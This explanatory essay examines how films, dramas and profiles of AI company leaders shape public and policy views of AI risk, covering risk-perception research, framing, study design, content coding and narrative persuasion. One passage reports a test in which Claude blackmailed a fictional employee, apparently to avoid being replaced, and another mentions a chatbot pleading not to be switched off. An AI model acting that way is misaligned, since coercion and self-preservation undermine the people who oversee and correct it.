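# How films, profiles and other stories about AI's builders affect public and policy views of AI risk

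## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a documentary about artificial intelligence directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. It opened in US cinemas on 27 March 2026 and was on Netflix by mid-September. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks more than 40 people, including the heads of three of the companies building AI, what it is and whether he should fear it. The film is one of many recent documentaries, dramas, magazine profiles and books that present AI through its builders, meaning the people who lead or work at the companies developing advanced AI.

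The team wanted the film to change minds. Daniel Kwan, one of its producers, told its distributor, Focus Features, that they needed "to bring clarity to the conversation". In the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* (2026), he hoped viewers would leave certain of only one thing, that "the default path we're on is not the one we want". Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center, a non-profit, appear in the film and have promoted it. Their hopes for it are more ambitious than Kwan's. Raskin said that the two of them had wanted "a Day After for AI" for a couple of years, referring to the 1983 television drama about nuclear war that they credit with helping to turn President Reagan towards disarmament. Harris told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that he hoped the film would be something like *An Inconvenient Truth*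 or *The Social Dilemma* for AI. When the film reached Netflix, the Center called for "massive public pressure that shifts culture, law, and incentives" in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026).

These hopes differ, so different evidence would be needed to show that each had been fulfilled. Kwan's hope concerns what ordinary viewers believe, while the Center's extends to the law. The story about Reagan concerns a single viewer, the president. Raskin described people gasping, laughing and crying at the Sundance premiere, which is good evidence that the film moved them while they watched but doesn't show what they believed a month later.

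### Five things a story can change

"What the public thinks of AI" covers at least five separate things, and a survey needs a separate question for each. The wordings below are only examples.

| What may change | A question that would measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Salience: how much AI is on a person's mind | What are the most important problems facing the country? (Does the person name AI unprompted?) |
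| Belief about how likely a harm is | What is the chance that AI causes human extinction this century? |
| Worry | How worried are you about AI? |
| Trust in developers: belief that AI companies and their leaders are competent, honest and concerned for the public | How far do you trust AI companies to put safety before profit? |
| Support for policy | Should the government slow the development of advanced AI? |

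Suppose a schoolteacher had given AI little thought before she saw the film. For weeks afterwards, she notices every news item about it and brings it up at dinner. She also worries more. But she puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at one in twenty, just as she would have before, because she had already heard the warnings and the film gave her no reason to change her estimate. She trusts the companies more because their leaders seemed frank about the danger, so she sees less need for a new law. A pollster could therefore conclude that the film had succeeded or that it had backfired, depending on whether the poll asked only about worry or only about regulation.

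The five can be divided further. A belief about how likely a harm is differs from a belief about how bad it would be, and US voters and AI experts judged the two separately for 18 scenarios in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). The kind of harm a question is about also matters. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Immediate harms are those AI already causes or may soon cause, such as bias, fraud, job loss and harm to children. A film could easily raise concern about one kind without changing concern about the other.

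Surveys often combine different beliefs about AI risk into one measure. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), respondents rated their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm them personally, people in the USA, and future generations. Their four answers were averaged to give a score for perceived risk. If a film raised agreement with the extinction statement by one point without changing the other three, the score would rise by only a quarter of a point, and readers could not tell from the average which belief had changed. The survey did measure trust in companies separately from trust in government and trust in AI technologies, and support for slowing AI development separately from support for banning advanced AI.

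"Trust" needs the most careful definition. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, found that researchers use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" almost interchangeably. It also found that "trust" may refer to a system's reliability, to the institution using it or to its developers. For a film about builders, the relevant sense is trust in the developers. A viewer may, for example, find ChatGPT dependable but still distrust the company that makes it.

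Harris also hoped the film would create common knowledge, so that worried viewers would know that others were worried too. This does not fit the table because it is a belief about other people. Researchers would have to ask about it directly in a survey, for instance by having respondents guess how many of their neighbours share their concern.

### Why some risks feel larger than others

How much people worry about a risk can differ from how likely they think it is, and psychologists have studied one reason for this since the 1970s. Paul Slovic argued that people do not judge a risk mainly by the number of deaths they expect from it. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) gives radiation as an example. The public in the United States and elsewhere sees nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and naturally occurring radon gas as much lower ones. Most radiation experts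 rate the nuclear industry as less risky than the public does, and X-rays and radon as riskier. Slovic explains that what people will accept depends partly on their trust in those who manage a technology.

The method behind such findings is called the psychometric paradigm. Researchers ask people how risky various hazards are, have them rate each hazard on a list of traits, and then look at which traits go with high ratings of risk. In *Rating the Risks*, an early study of this kind, three groups of lay people and a group of experts judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. For the 25 that had estimates of yearly deaths, the experts' ratings followed those estimates closely and the lay ratings did so only moderately. The researchers could predict two of the lay groups' ratings almost perfectly from how much dread a hazard aroused, how likely a mishap was to kill,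 and how many deaths people expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, the deaths expected in a disastrous year mattered most, and almost 40% of respondents thought that such a year would bring more than 10,000.

The traits tend to fall into two groups. *Dread* covers harm that seems uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, terrifying and widespread. *Unknown risk* covers harm that is new, delayed, and poorly understood by the people exposed to it or by scientists. In the early study, nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of the scale on every trait.

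*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) places generative AI on this map. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, rated seven digital hazards for the study. On seven-point scales, generative AI averaged 4.39 for dread, a little above the midpoint but below malware and the theft of identities or passwords. It had the highest average for unknown risk, at 4.50, followed by sharing information on social media, at 3.56. Yet the workers rated it the second least risky hazard overall, at 3.94, above only browsing the internet. The questionnaire described generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT among the examples, so the results do not show how the same workers would rate a system that might escape human control.

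The Italian result also suggests that dread has more support than unfamiliarity, although the textbook version of Slovic's account gives them equal weight. Workers who dreaded generative AI more rated it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but finding it more unfamiliar had almost no correlation with perceived risk (−0.05). Larger data sets raise a similar doubt about the textbook version. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, shortly before ChatGPT came out. One dimension, mostly dread, correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. Unfamiliarity did not form a clear second dimension, and traits such as new or old were at least as closely related to the first. *Public health crisis as a stress test*, which used US data on COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, also found that the traits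 did not always fall into Slovic's two groups.

Several of the dread traits concern whether anyone can stop the harm and whether the people exposed to it chose to be. A film scene in which a chief executive cannot reassure an expectant father raises both concerns without giving any probabilities. If Slovic is right, such a scene could make viewers much more worried while barely changing their estimate of the probability of disaster.

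### What a frame is

Two films can use the same facts and lead their audiences to different conclusions. Researchers describe this as a difference in framing. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the usual definition in 1993. He wrote that to frame something is to select some aspects of reality and make them prominent in a text, in order to promote one or more of four things: a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment, or a remedy. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, and a text need not perform all four.

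In the Center's message about the Netflix release, the problem is what AI may do to jobs, surveillance, relationships, children and society, and the cause is the race among AI companies. The moral judgment is that AI should serve everyone and not "a select few", and the remedy is public pressure on culture, law and incentives. Someone who accepted every fact in the message could frame those facts differently, for example by naming foreign rivals as the cause and faster development at home as the remedy. Both versions might worry an audience equally, but they would push its views on regulation in opposite directions.

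Entman used "salience" to mean how prominent a point is within a text, but in the table above it means how much an issue is on people's minds. A frame is part of the story, and viewers don't necessarily adopt it. They may well accept a film's account of the problem and ignore its remedy.

### Four kinds of story

A documentary shows real people in real footage that its makers select and arrange. In a drama based on real people, actors speak lines that a screenwriter invented or reconstructed, as in *The Social Network* (2010), about the founders of Facebook. A profile is a long article about one person, usually based on interviews with the subject and people who know them, and its writer often depends on the subject for access. A written scenario describes an imagined future as a sequence of events. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, which a small group of forecasters published in 2025. It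 tells the story of a race between AI developers and has two endings, in one of which humanity dies.

Audiences are expected to believe different things about documentaries, dramas and scenarios. Viewers of a documentary can reasonably assume that the person on screen said the words, though editing may have changed their order or the question they appear to answer. Viewers of a drama can't assume that the person portrayed said the words at all. Readers of a scenario know that the events have not happened and have to judge whether they could.

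The precedents Harris and Raskin chose belong to several of these kinds. *An Inconvenient Truth* is a documentary built around a lecture by Al Gore, *The Social Dilemma* mixes interviews with acted scenes, and *The Day After* is fiction with invented characters. Kwan also pointed out that nuclear war has one obvious worst case, which a film can show, whereas AI touches so many parts of life that "you could make a million movies". The effect of *The Day After* on its audience is therefore at best a rough guide to the effect of a film of interviews.

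### Telling a film's effect from everything else

Suppose a pollster surveys the public a month after a film about AI comes out, and 70% of those who saw it say they are worried about AI, compared with 50% of those who did not. (These numbers are invented.) People who already care about a subject are the most likely to watch a film about it. This is called self-selection, and it could produce the whole 20-point gap even if the film changed nobody's mind.

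A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, helps. Say the pollster had also questioned these people before the release, and that 64% of the future viewers and 48% of the others were worried then. The viewers have risen by six points and the others by two. The people who did not see the film serve as a control group, a comparison that shows what happened without it. Their two points presumably come from news and other events that reached everybody, which leaves four points for the film:

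(70 − 64) − (50 − 48) = 4

Even the four points are uncertain, because people who buy a ticket for a film about AI may be following the news about it more closely than others, and their worry might have grown faster even without the film. Two polls of different people, before and after the release, would be weaker evidence because they could not show who had changed their views or whether those people had seen the film.

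A randomised experiment avoids self-selection. The researcher recruits, say, 1,000 people and randomly assigns half to watch the film and half to watch something unrelated. Worriers, enthusiasts and close readers of the news then end up in both halves in roughly equal numbers, so if the halves later differ by more than chance would produce, the film caused the difference. With 500 people in each half and opinion divided about evenly, chance alone can produce a gap of around six percentage points, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect of four.

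Experiments also have limits. Many participants would never have chosen to see the film, and they may react differently from the people who did. They often watch alone and answer questions straight away, whereas Kwan urged people to see *The AI Doc* in a full cinema and talk about it afterwards. An experiment's results are reliable for the people and conditions it tested, but applying them to a cinema audience takes further argument.

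Research on AI has mostly used the weaker methods. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments, which randomly assign respondents different texts or questions. The review found hardly any empirical work on attitudes to artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most kinds of mental work), the subject of many of these films.

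## Describing how a film or profile presents AI's builders

Before studying how *The AI Doc* affected its audience, an evaluator needs a record of what was on screen that someone else could reproduce. Media researchers make such a record by coding, which means dividing a work into short units and answering the same questions about each one, under rules written beforehand.

### What to record

The most convenient unit for coding a film is the scene, an unbroken stretch with one topic and one set of speakers. For a profile or a book, it is the paragraph or the page. The coder records who speaks and for how many seconds, and keeps the scenes in order because viewers hear later speakers with the earlier ones in mind.

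Coders need a shared rule for "who speaks." Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the pessimists in *The AI Doc*, used to work at OpenAI, so one coder might count him as a builder and another as a critic. Either classification is fine as long as both coders use the same one. The simplest rule is to classify people by the job they held when interviewed and to mark former employees.

Films and profiles often cast the builder in one of four roles. The hero overcomes obstacles to make something people need. The villain knows of a danger but goes ahead for money or power. The regretful creator comes to fear the invention, as J. Robert Oppenheimer did with the atomic bomb. The builder trapped in a race wants to slow down but believes that rivals would not.

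The choice between villain and captive matters a good deal for policy. Replacing a villainous chief executive would help, but a captive's successor would face the same competitors and probably do the same things, so only a rule that binds every company would change much. The coder therefore also records whom the scene holds responsible, what remedy anyone proposes, and who is supposed to carry it out, answering "nobody" or "none" where appropriate.

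Another useful column for films built from interviews records whether anyone on screen questions what a speaker has just claimed. Much of the argument over *The AI Doc* is about this.

The coder should work only from the film, not from what its makers told reporters. Co-director Charlie Tyrell told Bui in *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, "I believe in the technology, but I don't believe in the tech companies." Daniel Roher said he was "really scared" in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), more than six months after the cinema release. Both remarks are blunter than the word "apocaloptimist", but they come from publicity interviews that many viewers will never have come across.

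### *The AI Doc*, part by part

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the film section by section in *Movie Review*. The table follows his account and adds details from other reviewers.

| Part | Main speakers | What the audience hears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The danger | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Connor Leahy, Jeffrey Ladish, Ajeya Cotra | AI much smarter than people, with other goals, could wipe them out |
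| The promise | Peter Diamandis, Guillaume Verdon, Daniela Amodei | Technology has made life better before and AI will do more of it |
| Present harms | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru | Deepfakes, inequality, lost jobs, use of power and water |
| The race | Leahy, Tristan Harris, Demis Hassabis | Competition makes caution hard, and stopping needs everyone's agreement |
| The chief executives | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Hassabis | The risks are real; test carefully, involve governments, coordinate between countries |
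| The ending | Roher, Harris | A hopeful false ending, then a call to act |

Roher's coming fatherhood connects the parts of the film. He asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects AI to kill everyone, says he won't, while the optimists say there has never been a better time. After the pessimists have frightened Roher, his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, tells him she needs him to find hope, so he goes to the optimists. The film thus introduces them as comfort, before anyone has answered the pessimists' arguments. Mowshowitz likes that the film shows this openly.

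Even careful viewers divide the film differently. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) also count the pessimists, the optimists and the chief executives as separate groups. But they describe everyone in between as one group that helps Roher steer between the extremes, while Mowshowitz splits that part of the film into present harms and the race. They also point out that many of this group's clips come from interviews the audience has already seen. A coder who used Muldowney and Bender's division might conclude that the film has no distinct section on immediate harms, so coders should set the rule for where a scene starts before the first viewing.

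The reviewers agree on the order of speakers but don't time them, so a coder would have to. The film lasts 104 minutes and has about 40 interviewees, so each would average about two and a half minutes even if there were no animation, narration or family scenes. The team chose the interviewees from about 140 people it spoke to beforehand, according to Silverstein, in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*.

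The film presents the three chief executives differently. Altman appears as a fellow expectant father. He and Roher congratulate each other, and Silverstein reports that the line "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March" drew something between a laugh and a gasp at the premiere. When Roher asks what the companies will do to keep people safe, Altman answers that they will test each new model, release it gradually, see whether it is safe and then take the next step. Amodei comes closest to the role of captive. *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk* (Liedtke, 2026) describes a scene in which he tells Roher, "You can't step in front of the train and stop it." Hassabis says that any coordination would have to be international.

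The film also includes a comparison of the chief executives to Oppenheimer. A coder should not tick "creator who regrets" on that basis alone, since a speaker can compare a builder to Oppenheimer even if the builder regrets nothing. A sensible rule would require a scene in which the builder himself expresses regret.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to take part in the film, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed but never turned up. A coding sheet should list both as missing, because viewers will base their picture of "the people building AI" on the three who came and answered friendly questions.

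The film places most of the responsibility on the race to build AI. Harris wants a narrow path between letting everyone build at full speed, which he says would end in disaster, and shutting AI down, which would give up its benefits. The remedy at the end is for viewers to press their representatives and seek an international agreement, and a QR code takes them to a website. This remedy relies first on citizens and then on governments. Nobody asks viewers to stop using a company's products, although Roher told Bui that he spends his own money on companies that share his values.

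### The same people in other roles

Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at the same Sundance festival, deliberately leaves out the chief executives. "I wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices," Veatch said in an interview that Bui quotes. She spoke instead to about three dozen historians, philosophers, critics and other experts, who trace the idea of artificial intelligence back through statistics to eugenics and describe the environmental damage and mistreatment of workers behind today's systems. Present-day builders get almost no speaking time but much of the blame, so the sheet needs a column for who is talked about as well as one for who talks. The remedy entry would be short, since Bui found that the film "mostly lets you sit with the bleak reality". The film had no distributor in March 2026, but its website now lists a PBS channel on YouTube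 and Amazon Prime among the places to watch it.

Sam Altman ignored months of interview requests from the director Adam Bhala Lough, so for *Deepfaking Sam Altman* Lough had an engineer build a chatbot that imitates Altman and made it the main character. At one point the bot pleads with Lough not to switch it off. Researchers coding the film should not count the bot's lines as a builder's testimony, because Altman didn't say them, though some viewers may well remember them as his.

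Luca Guadagnino's drama *Artificial*, written by Simon Rich, has an outright villain. It covers the days in 2023 when OpenAI fired and then rehired Altman, played by Andrew Garfield. *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026) describes Altman as a schemer and the hero as Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who struggles almost alone to stop what he helped to start. Sutskever is both the hero and a creator with regrets, so the coding sheet has to allow two roles for one person. In *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, Ryan (2026) found the film closer to *The Wolf of Wall Street*, about a crooked stockbroker, than to the Facebook drama *The Social Network*, which he thought at least presented Mark Zuckerberg as human.

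The film nearly lost its cinema release. Amazon MGM, which had backed the $40 million production, dropped it in June 2026, a few months after Amazon and OpenAI agreed a $50 billion partnership. Bogen treats these business ties as the reason. According to the entertainment site AceShowbiz, Amazon MGM denied that the film's subject or its portrayal of Altman influenced the decision. Altman also denied any part in it and said he had never discussed the film with Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, as Welch (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision*. The timing looks bad for Amazon but is weak evidence that the partnership caused the decision. Netflix and Focus Features, the distributor of *The AI Doc*, also stopped pursuing the film, so Amazon's deal cannot be the only reason it had trouble finding a distributor.

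Neon, a smaller distributor, bought *Artificial* and held the premiere at the New York Film Festival on 5 October. The film opens in selected US cinemas on 25 December and more widely in January, according to *Andrew Garfield is Sam Altman in 'Artificial' teaser trailer*, a report by the radio station KJLH. Altman, who had seen only the trailer, told CNBC that "it looks like an awful movie" (quoted in Sottile, 2026, *Hollywood turns on big tech*).

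Until Christmas, most people will know *Artificial* only through its trailers, so researchers coding the film should treat the trailers as separate works. *Sam Altman Can't Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for 'Artificial'* (Strange, 2026) describes one in which Altman plays Candy Crush on his phone while his staff beg him to take safety seriously. That scene would be coded as showing a builder as a villain who is personally responsible, with no remedy offered. The full film may be less simple. In *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*, Albergotti (2026) complained that the marketing had turned a good story about a start-up into a Bond film without Bond.

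Greg Kohs made the documentary *The Thinking Game*, about Demis Hassabis and DeepMind, over several years with the company's cooperation. DeepMind put it on YouTube for free in November 2025. The film's hero is Hassabis, a former chess prodigy whose team works out how to predict the shapes of proteins. Because the obstacle is a scientific problem, the story leaves little room for a culprit or a political remedy.

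Journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) is mainly about OpenAI and covers many of the same events as *Artificial*, but Hao blames a system as much as one man. She compares the leading companies to colonial empires that take other people's data, labour, land and water. She proposes resistance by workers and communities, and smaller AI systems built for particular purposes. Hao also speaks in *The AI Doc*.

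Profiles usually follow one builder and tend to explain his actions through his life story. Alex Kantrowitz's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) tells how Amodei's father died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later. This makes Amodei's hurry to build AI look like a wish to spare other families the same loss, and his warnings look like the worries of someone who wants the cures to arrive. *Time* magazine instead presented a group, naming "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year for 2025. One of its covers showed eight of them sitting on a steel beam high above a city, imitating a famous photograph of New York construction workers. The image presents them as people who build things at some risk, though the risk in the photograph was to the workers themselves.

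These works give the same person different roles. *The AI Doc* presents Amodei as a captive on a train, while Kantrowitz's profile presents him as a bereaved son in a hurry. Roher portrays Altman as a soft-spoken father-to-be, and Guadagnino portrays him as a liar. An evaluator who writes only "the story was about Sam Altman" has therefore recorded very little about what the audience saw.

### The dispute over *The AI Doc*

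Bender, a linguist who appears in the film, and the journalist Decca Muldowney call it a vehicle for "hype of the doomer-booster variety". They argue that the pessimists and the optimists both assume AI is about to become enormously powerful, so setting them against each other never tests that assumption. They also object to statements that nobody on screen corrects. One speaker says AI can produce images "from scratch", although image generators depend on huge collections of existing pictures. Another says AI can find the patterns of the whole universe much as a language model learns where full stops go. Bender had agreed to be interviewed because she expected Roher to help his audience make sense of such talk. She and Muldowney much prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, in which Bender also appears.

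Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argues in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* that the film gives fringe predictions the same standing as mainstream expertise, for instance by putting Yudkowsky alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. She also says it wrongly presents Harris as a reasonable moderate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk from AI, gave his Center for Humane Technology $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about that risk.

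The grant is a fair reason to doubt that Harris is neutral, but it doesn't show that anything he says in the film is false. Viewers would have been better informed if they had known about it. The chief executives have far more money at stake, though their job titles make that obvious. Without taking sides, a coder can note each speaker's funding and affiliations and whether the audience learns of them.

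Weiss-Blatt also lists three factual errors, and they are not equally strong.

The best example concerns an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed a fictional employee. Ladish tells Roher that it "learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put the model under heavy pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before they got that result. Both statements can be true, since researchers can build a situation that leads a model to blackmail someone even if nobody trained it to. But the set-up affects how alarming the result is. Silverstein's report from the premiere says that an AI system learned to blackmail a chief executive because it feared being replaced, without mentioning that this happened in a test.

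The second is Leahy's claim that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt lists many laws that already apply to AI, from consumer protection to anti-discrimination law. Most of these govern what companies do with AI once they have it, whereas Leahy was talking about building it, so the list only partly answers his point. The third is Hao's warning that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt notes that Hao had to correct a water figure in *Empire of AI* that was wrong by a factor of 4,500, and that data centres in Arizona's Maricopa County used about 905 million gallons in a year while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. The comparison is good evidence against the idea that data centres drain whole regions, but it doesn't settle whether one town with a small supply could run short.

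These two sets of critics would disagree about what makes a better film. Muldowney and Bender praise *Ghost in the Machine* for covering environmental damage, while Weiss-Blatt thinks the alarm about AI's water use is one of the things *The AI Doc* got wrong.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international ban on building AI smarter than humans, has published a guide for people who have just seen the film. It is Yudkowsky's own institute, so it isn't a neutral judge. In the guide, the institute responds to the charge of hype by pointing to the pace of progress. ChatGPT struggled with arithmetic at its release in November 2022, and two and a half years later AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the capabilities are invented, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that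 Roher let false statements pass. The ban the institute wants also goes further than the film's narrow path, so a coder should not enter "ban" under remedy just because the institute endorses the film.

Mowshowitz defends even the film's failure to challenge the optimists. He argues that they offered good cheer and the claim that technology has always worked out before, and that by letting them talk, Roher showed the audience they had nothing better. He adds that people on both sides recommended the film, including Verdon, the physicist known online as Beff Jezos who campaigns for faster AI development. But Mowshowitz also accepts that better arguments for optimism exist, and says nobody seems to have made them. Without the full interviews, the audience can't tell whether the optimists failed to make those arguments or the editors cut them, so the film is weak evidence of what the optimists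 had to say.

Mowshowitz and the critics agree that Roher did not press the chief executives hard, but they disagree about whether that was good. Mowshowitz says outright that Roher went easy on them, and calls this the right approach for an interviewer without technical training. A coding sheet can settle only disputes about the film's content, such as how often a claim goes unchallenged and how many of the unchallenged claims come from each camp.

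### Checking that two people code alike

A coding sheet is worth little if it records one person's impressions. The usual test is to have two people code the same scenes without consulting each other and then compare. Suppose they code 100 scenes from a film and answer one question about each: does this scene put the blame on the builders? (These numbers are invented.)

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
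| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First coder: yes | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| First coder: no | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 40 + 45 = 85 scenes, or 85%, but they would agree on about 50% by chance. The first coder says yes 48% of the time and the second 47%, so if they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes in 0.48 × 0.47 = 22.6% of scenes and both would say no in 0.52 × 0.53 = 27.6%.

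Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they agreed on everything. Landis and Koch, whose scale is widely used, call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff, an authority on content analysis, is stricter. For a closely related measure, he asks for 0.80 and accepts values down to about 0.67 only for tentative conclusions. With 100 scenes, the estimate is also rough, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.84. So a kappa of 0.70 is good enough to say that a film often blames the builders, but not to rank two films that differ by a few scenes.

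Correcting for chance agreement matters most when coders are looking for something rare. Suppose the same coders mark whether each scene proposes a remedy. Both say yes to 2 scenes and no to 83. Of the other 15, one coder alone says yes to 8 and the other alone says yes to 7. They still agree on 85% of scenes, but chance alone would produce about 83% agreement because nearly every answer is no, so kappa falls to about 0.13. The coders barely agree on which scenes propose a remedy, and reporting only the 85% would hide that. This is a real risk with a film like *The AI Doc*, where the call to action comes at the end.

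The 15 scenes on which the coders disagree are the most useful to review. If many of them resemble Amodei's remark about the train, one coder is probably hearing a builder excuse himself while the other hears him describe competition. The coders should agree on a rule, for example that a scene blames the builders only if someone says they could have acted otherwise. They should then test the rule on scenes neither has seen, because a rule written to fit these 15 may not work on others.

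Kappa measures how consistently two people score the same material, so it can be high when they share a prejudice. For example, two employees of an AI company might both hear Altman's testing plan as reassuring and score it alike every time. It is safer to pair someone who fears AI with someone who doesn't, and to tell neither of them what the evaluator hopes to find.

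## Predicting which beliefs a story can change

After coding a film, the evaluator predicts which of the five outcomes it should change, before looking at any audience data. Otherwise, the evaluator could easily pick whichever outcome changed and call it the film's effect. Researchers have proposed several ways that stories and news influence people, and these lead to different predictions.

### Absorption in the story

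Transportation is absorption in a story, and it leaves the reader little attention for doubt. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) describes transportation as attention, mental images and feelings all converging on the story's events.

In one experiment, 97 US students read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. The text never states that malls are dangerous or that psychiatric patients need more supervision, but a reader could infer both. The students then answered questions about such beliefs and rated how absorbed they had been in the story on 15 items. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common than the less absorbed half did, scoring 11.35 against 10.26 on a measure that combined two eight-option questions. They also thought more highly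 of the murdered girl.

That result alone could mean that people who already see the world as violent get more absorbed in violent stories. So the researchers asked another 50 students about their beliefs several weeks before they read the story, and those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed they became.

A later experiment deliberately reduced readers' absorption. Students read a story about a boy and his dog, stranded on an iceberg without food, who cannot bring themselves to kill each other. Some read it normally, while others had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader. On a seven-point index of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, the normal readers averaged 4.86, the distracted readers 4.65, and students who had not read the story 4.50. Distraction removed more than half of the story's effect. However, the distracted readers also remembered the story slightly less well,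 and the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically reliable after adjusting for memory. A second adjustment, based on the thoughts students wrote down, did not remove the difference.

Telling readers that a story was fiction made almost no difference in any of these experiments. If that holds for films, people who see *Artificial* could form new beliefs about OpenAI even though they know the dialogue is invented. But Green and Brock measured general beliefs about violence or loyalty, and viewers may be more careful about what they believe of a real, named person.

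Absorbed readers also marked fewer passages of "Murder at the Mall" as false or unconvincing, and Green and Appel (2024) list reduced resistance to persuasion as a possible result of transportation. One complaint about *The AI Doc* is that nobody in it corrects the claim that AI makes images "from scratch". The viewers who enjoy the film most are therefore probably the least likely to notice the problem themselves.

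Transportation predicts a shift towards whatever beliefs a story implies, so it can make people more or less afraid of AI. *The Thinking Game*, for example, implies that brilliant people with good intentions produce good technology. An evaluator should list such implications and include a survey question about each.

### Seeing events from one character's side

Identification means taking on a character's goals and seeing events from that character's position. It differs from liking, since a viewer can find Demis Hassabis charming without sharing his goals. Green and Brock measured liking, which helped explain the change in only one of their four belief measures.

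In 2012, Anneke de Graaf and colleagues in the Netherlands tested identification more directly. They wrote a story about two characters with opposite goals and told it from one character's perspective or the other's. Readers identified more with the character whose perspective they read, and their attitudes moved towards that character's.

The person who tells the story may matter more than how much screen time each builder gets. Kantrowitz's profile of Dario Amodei lets readers feel why a man who lost his father would hurry, which should make them trust him more. In *The AI Doc*, the audience mostly sees events as Daniel Roher, a frightened father-to-be, sees them. Identifying with him should raise worry. It might also raise trust in Sam Altman during the scene where the two men congratulate each other, because they briefly want the same thing.

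### What these effects mean for an audience of 100

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that fit it, pooled from 37 studies of 7,376 people. The correlation for attitudes was 0.19.

A correlation of 0.17 sounds negligible, since its square is 0.03, which means that exposure accounts for about 3% of the variation in belief. It looks larger when converted into people. The first step is to express it in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread. For two groups of equal size:

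d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.34 / 0.985 = 0.345

Suppose that 50 out of 100 people who have not seen a film agree that AI companies are moving too fast. If the film shifts everyone by 0.345 standard deviations, and opinions follow a bell curve, about 63 out of 100 viewers will agree. Most of the additional 13 were already close to agreeing. The same shift would raise a belief with only 10 supporters out of 100 to about 17, because fewer people start out close to agreeing. A film may therefore add fewer supporters when the survey asks whether extinction is probable, since few people may believe that at the start.

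Other estimates are mostly lower. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments on films, television, radio dramas and podcasts. Most of them, accounting for 63 comparisons, tested a story against no message or an unrelated one. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies and found a correlation of only 0.063.

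| Evidence | Effect in standard deviations | People agreeing out of 100, if 50 would have agreed anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Braddock and Dillard, beliefs | 0.345 | 63 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, all outcomes | 0.236 | 59 |
| The same, laboratory experiments only | 0.322 | 63 |
| The same, field experiments only | 0.112 | 54 |
| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | 0.126 | 55 |

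The field experiments are the best guide to how an ordinary audience will respond, but their average effect is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. A sensible starting guess is therefore that a film like *The AI Doc* wins over around four viewers in 100 on a question that divides people evenly, and winning over thirteen would be a surprisingly good result.

The health studies also found significant effects for audio and video but not for print. That is a reason to expect a smaller effect from a magazine profile than from a film, although Green and Brock got their results with printed stories.

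It is also unclear whether stories persuade better than plain information. In 14 direct comparisons, Rahmani and colleagues estimated an advantage of 0.231 for stories, but the plausible range ran from −0.133 to 0.595. Stories may matter mainly because more people choose to watch a film than an equally long lecture on AI policy.

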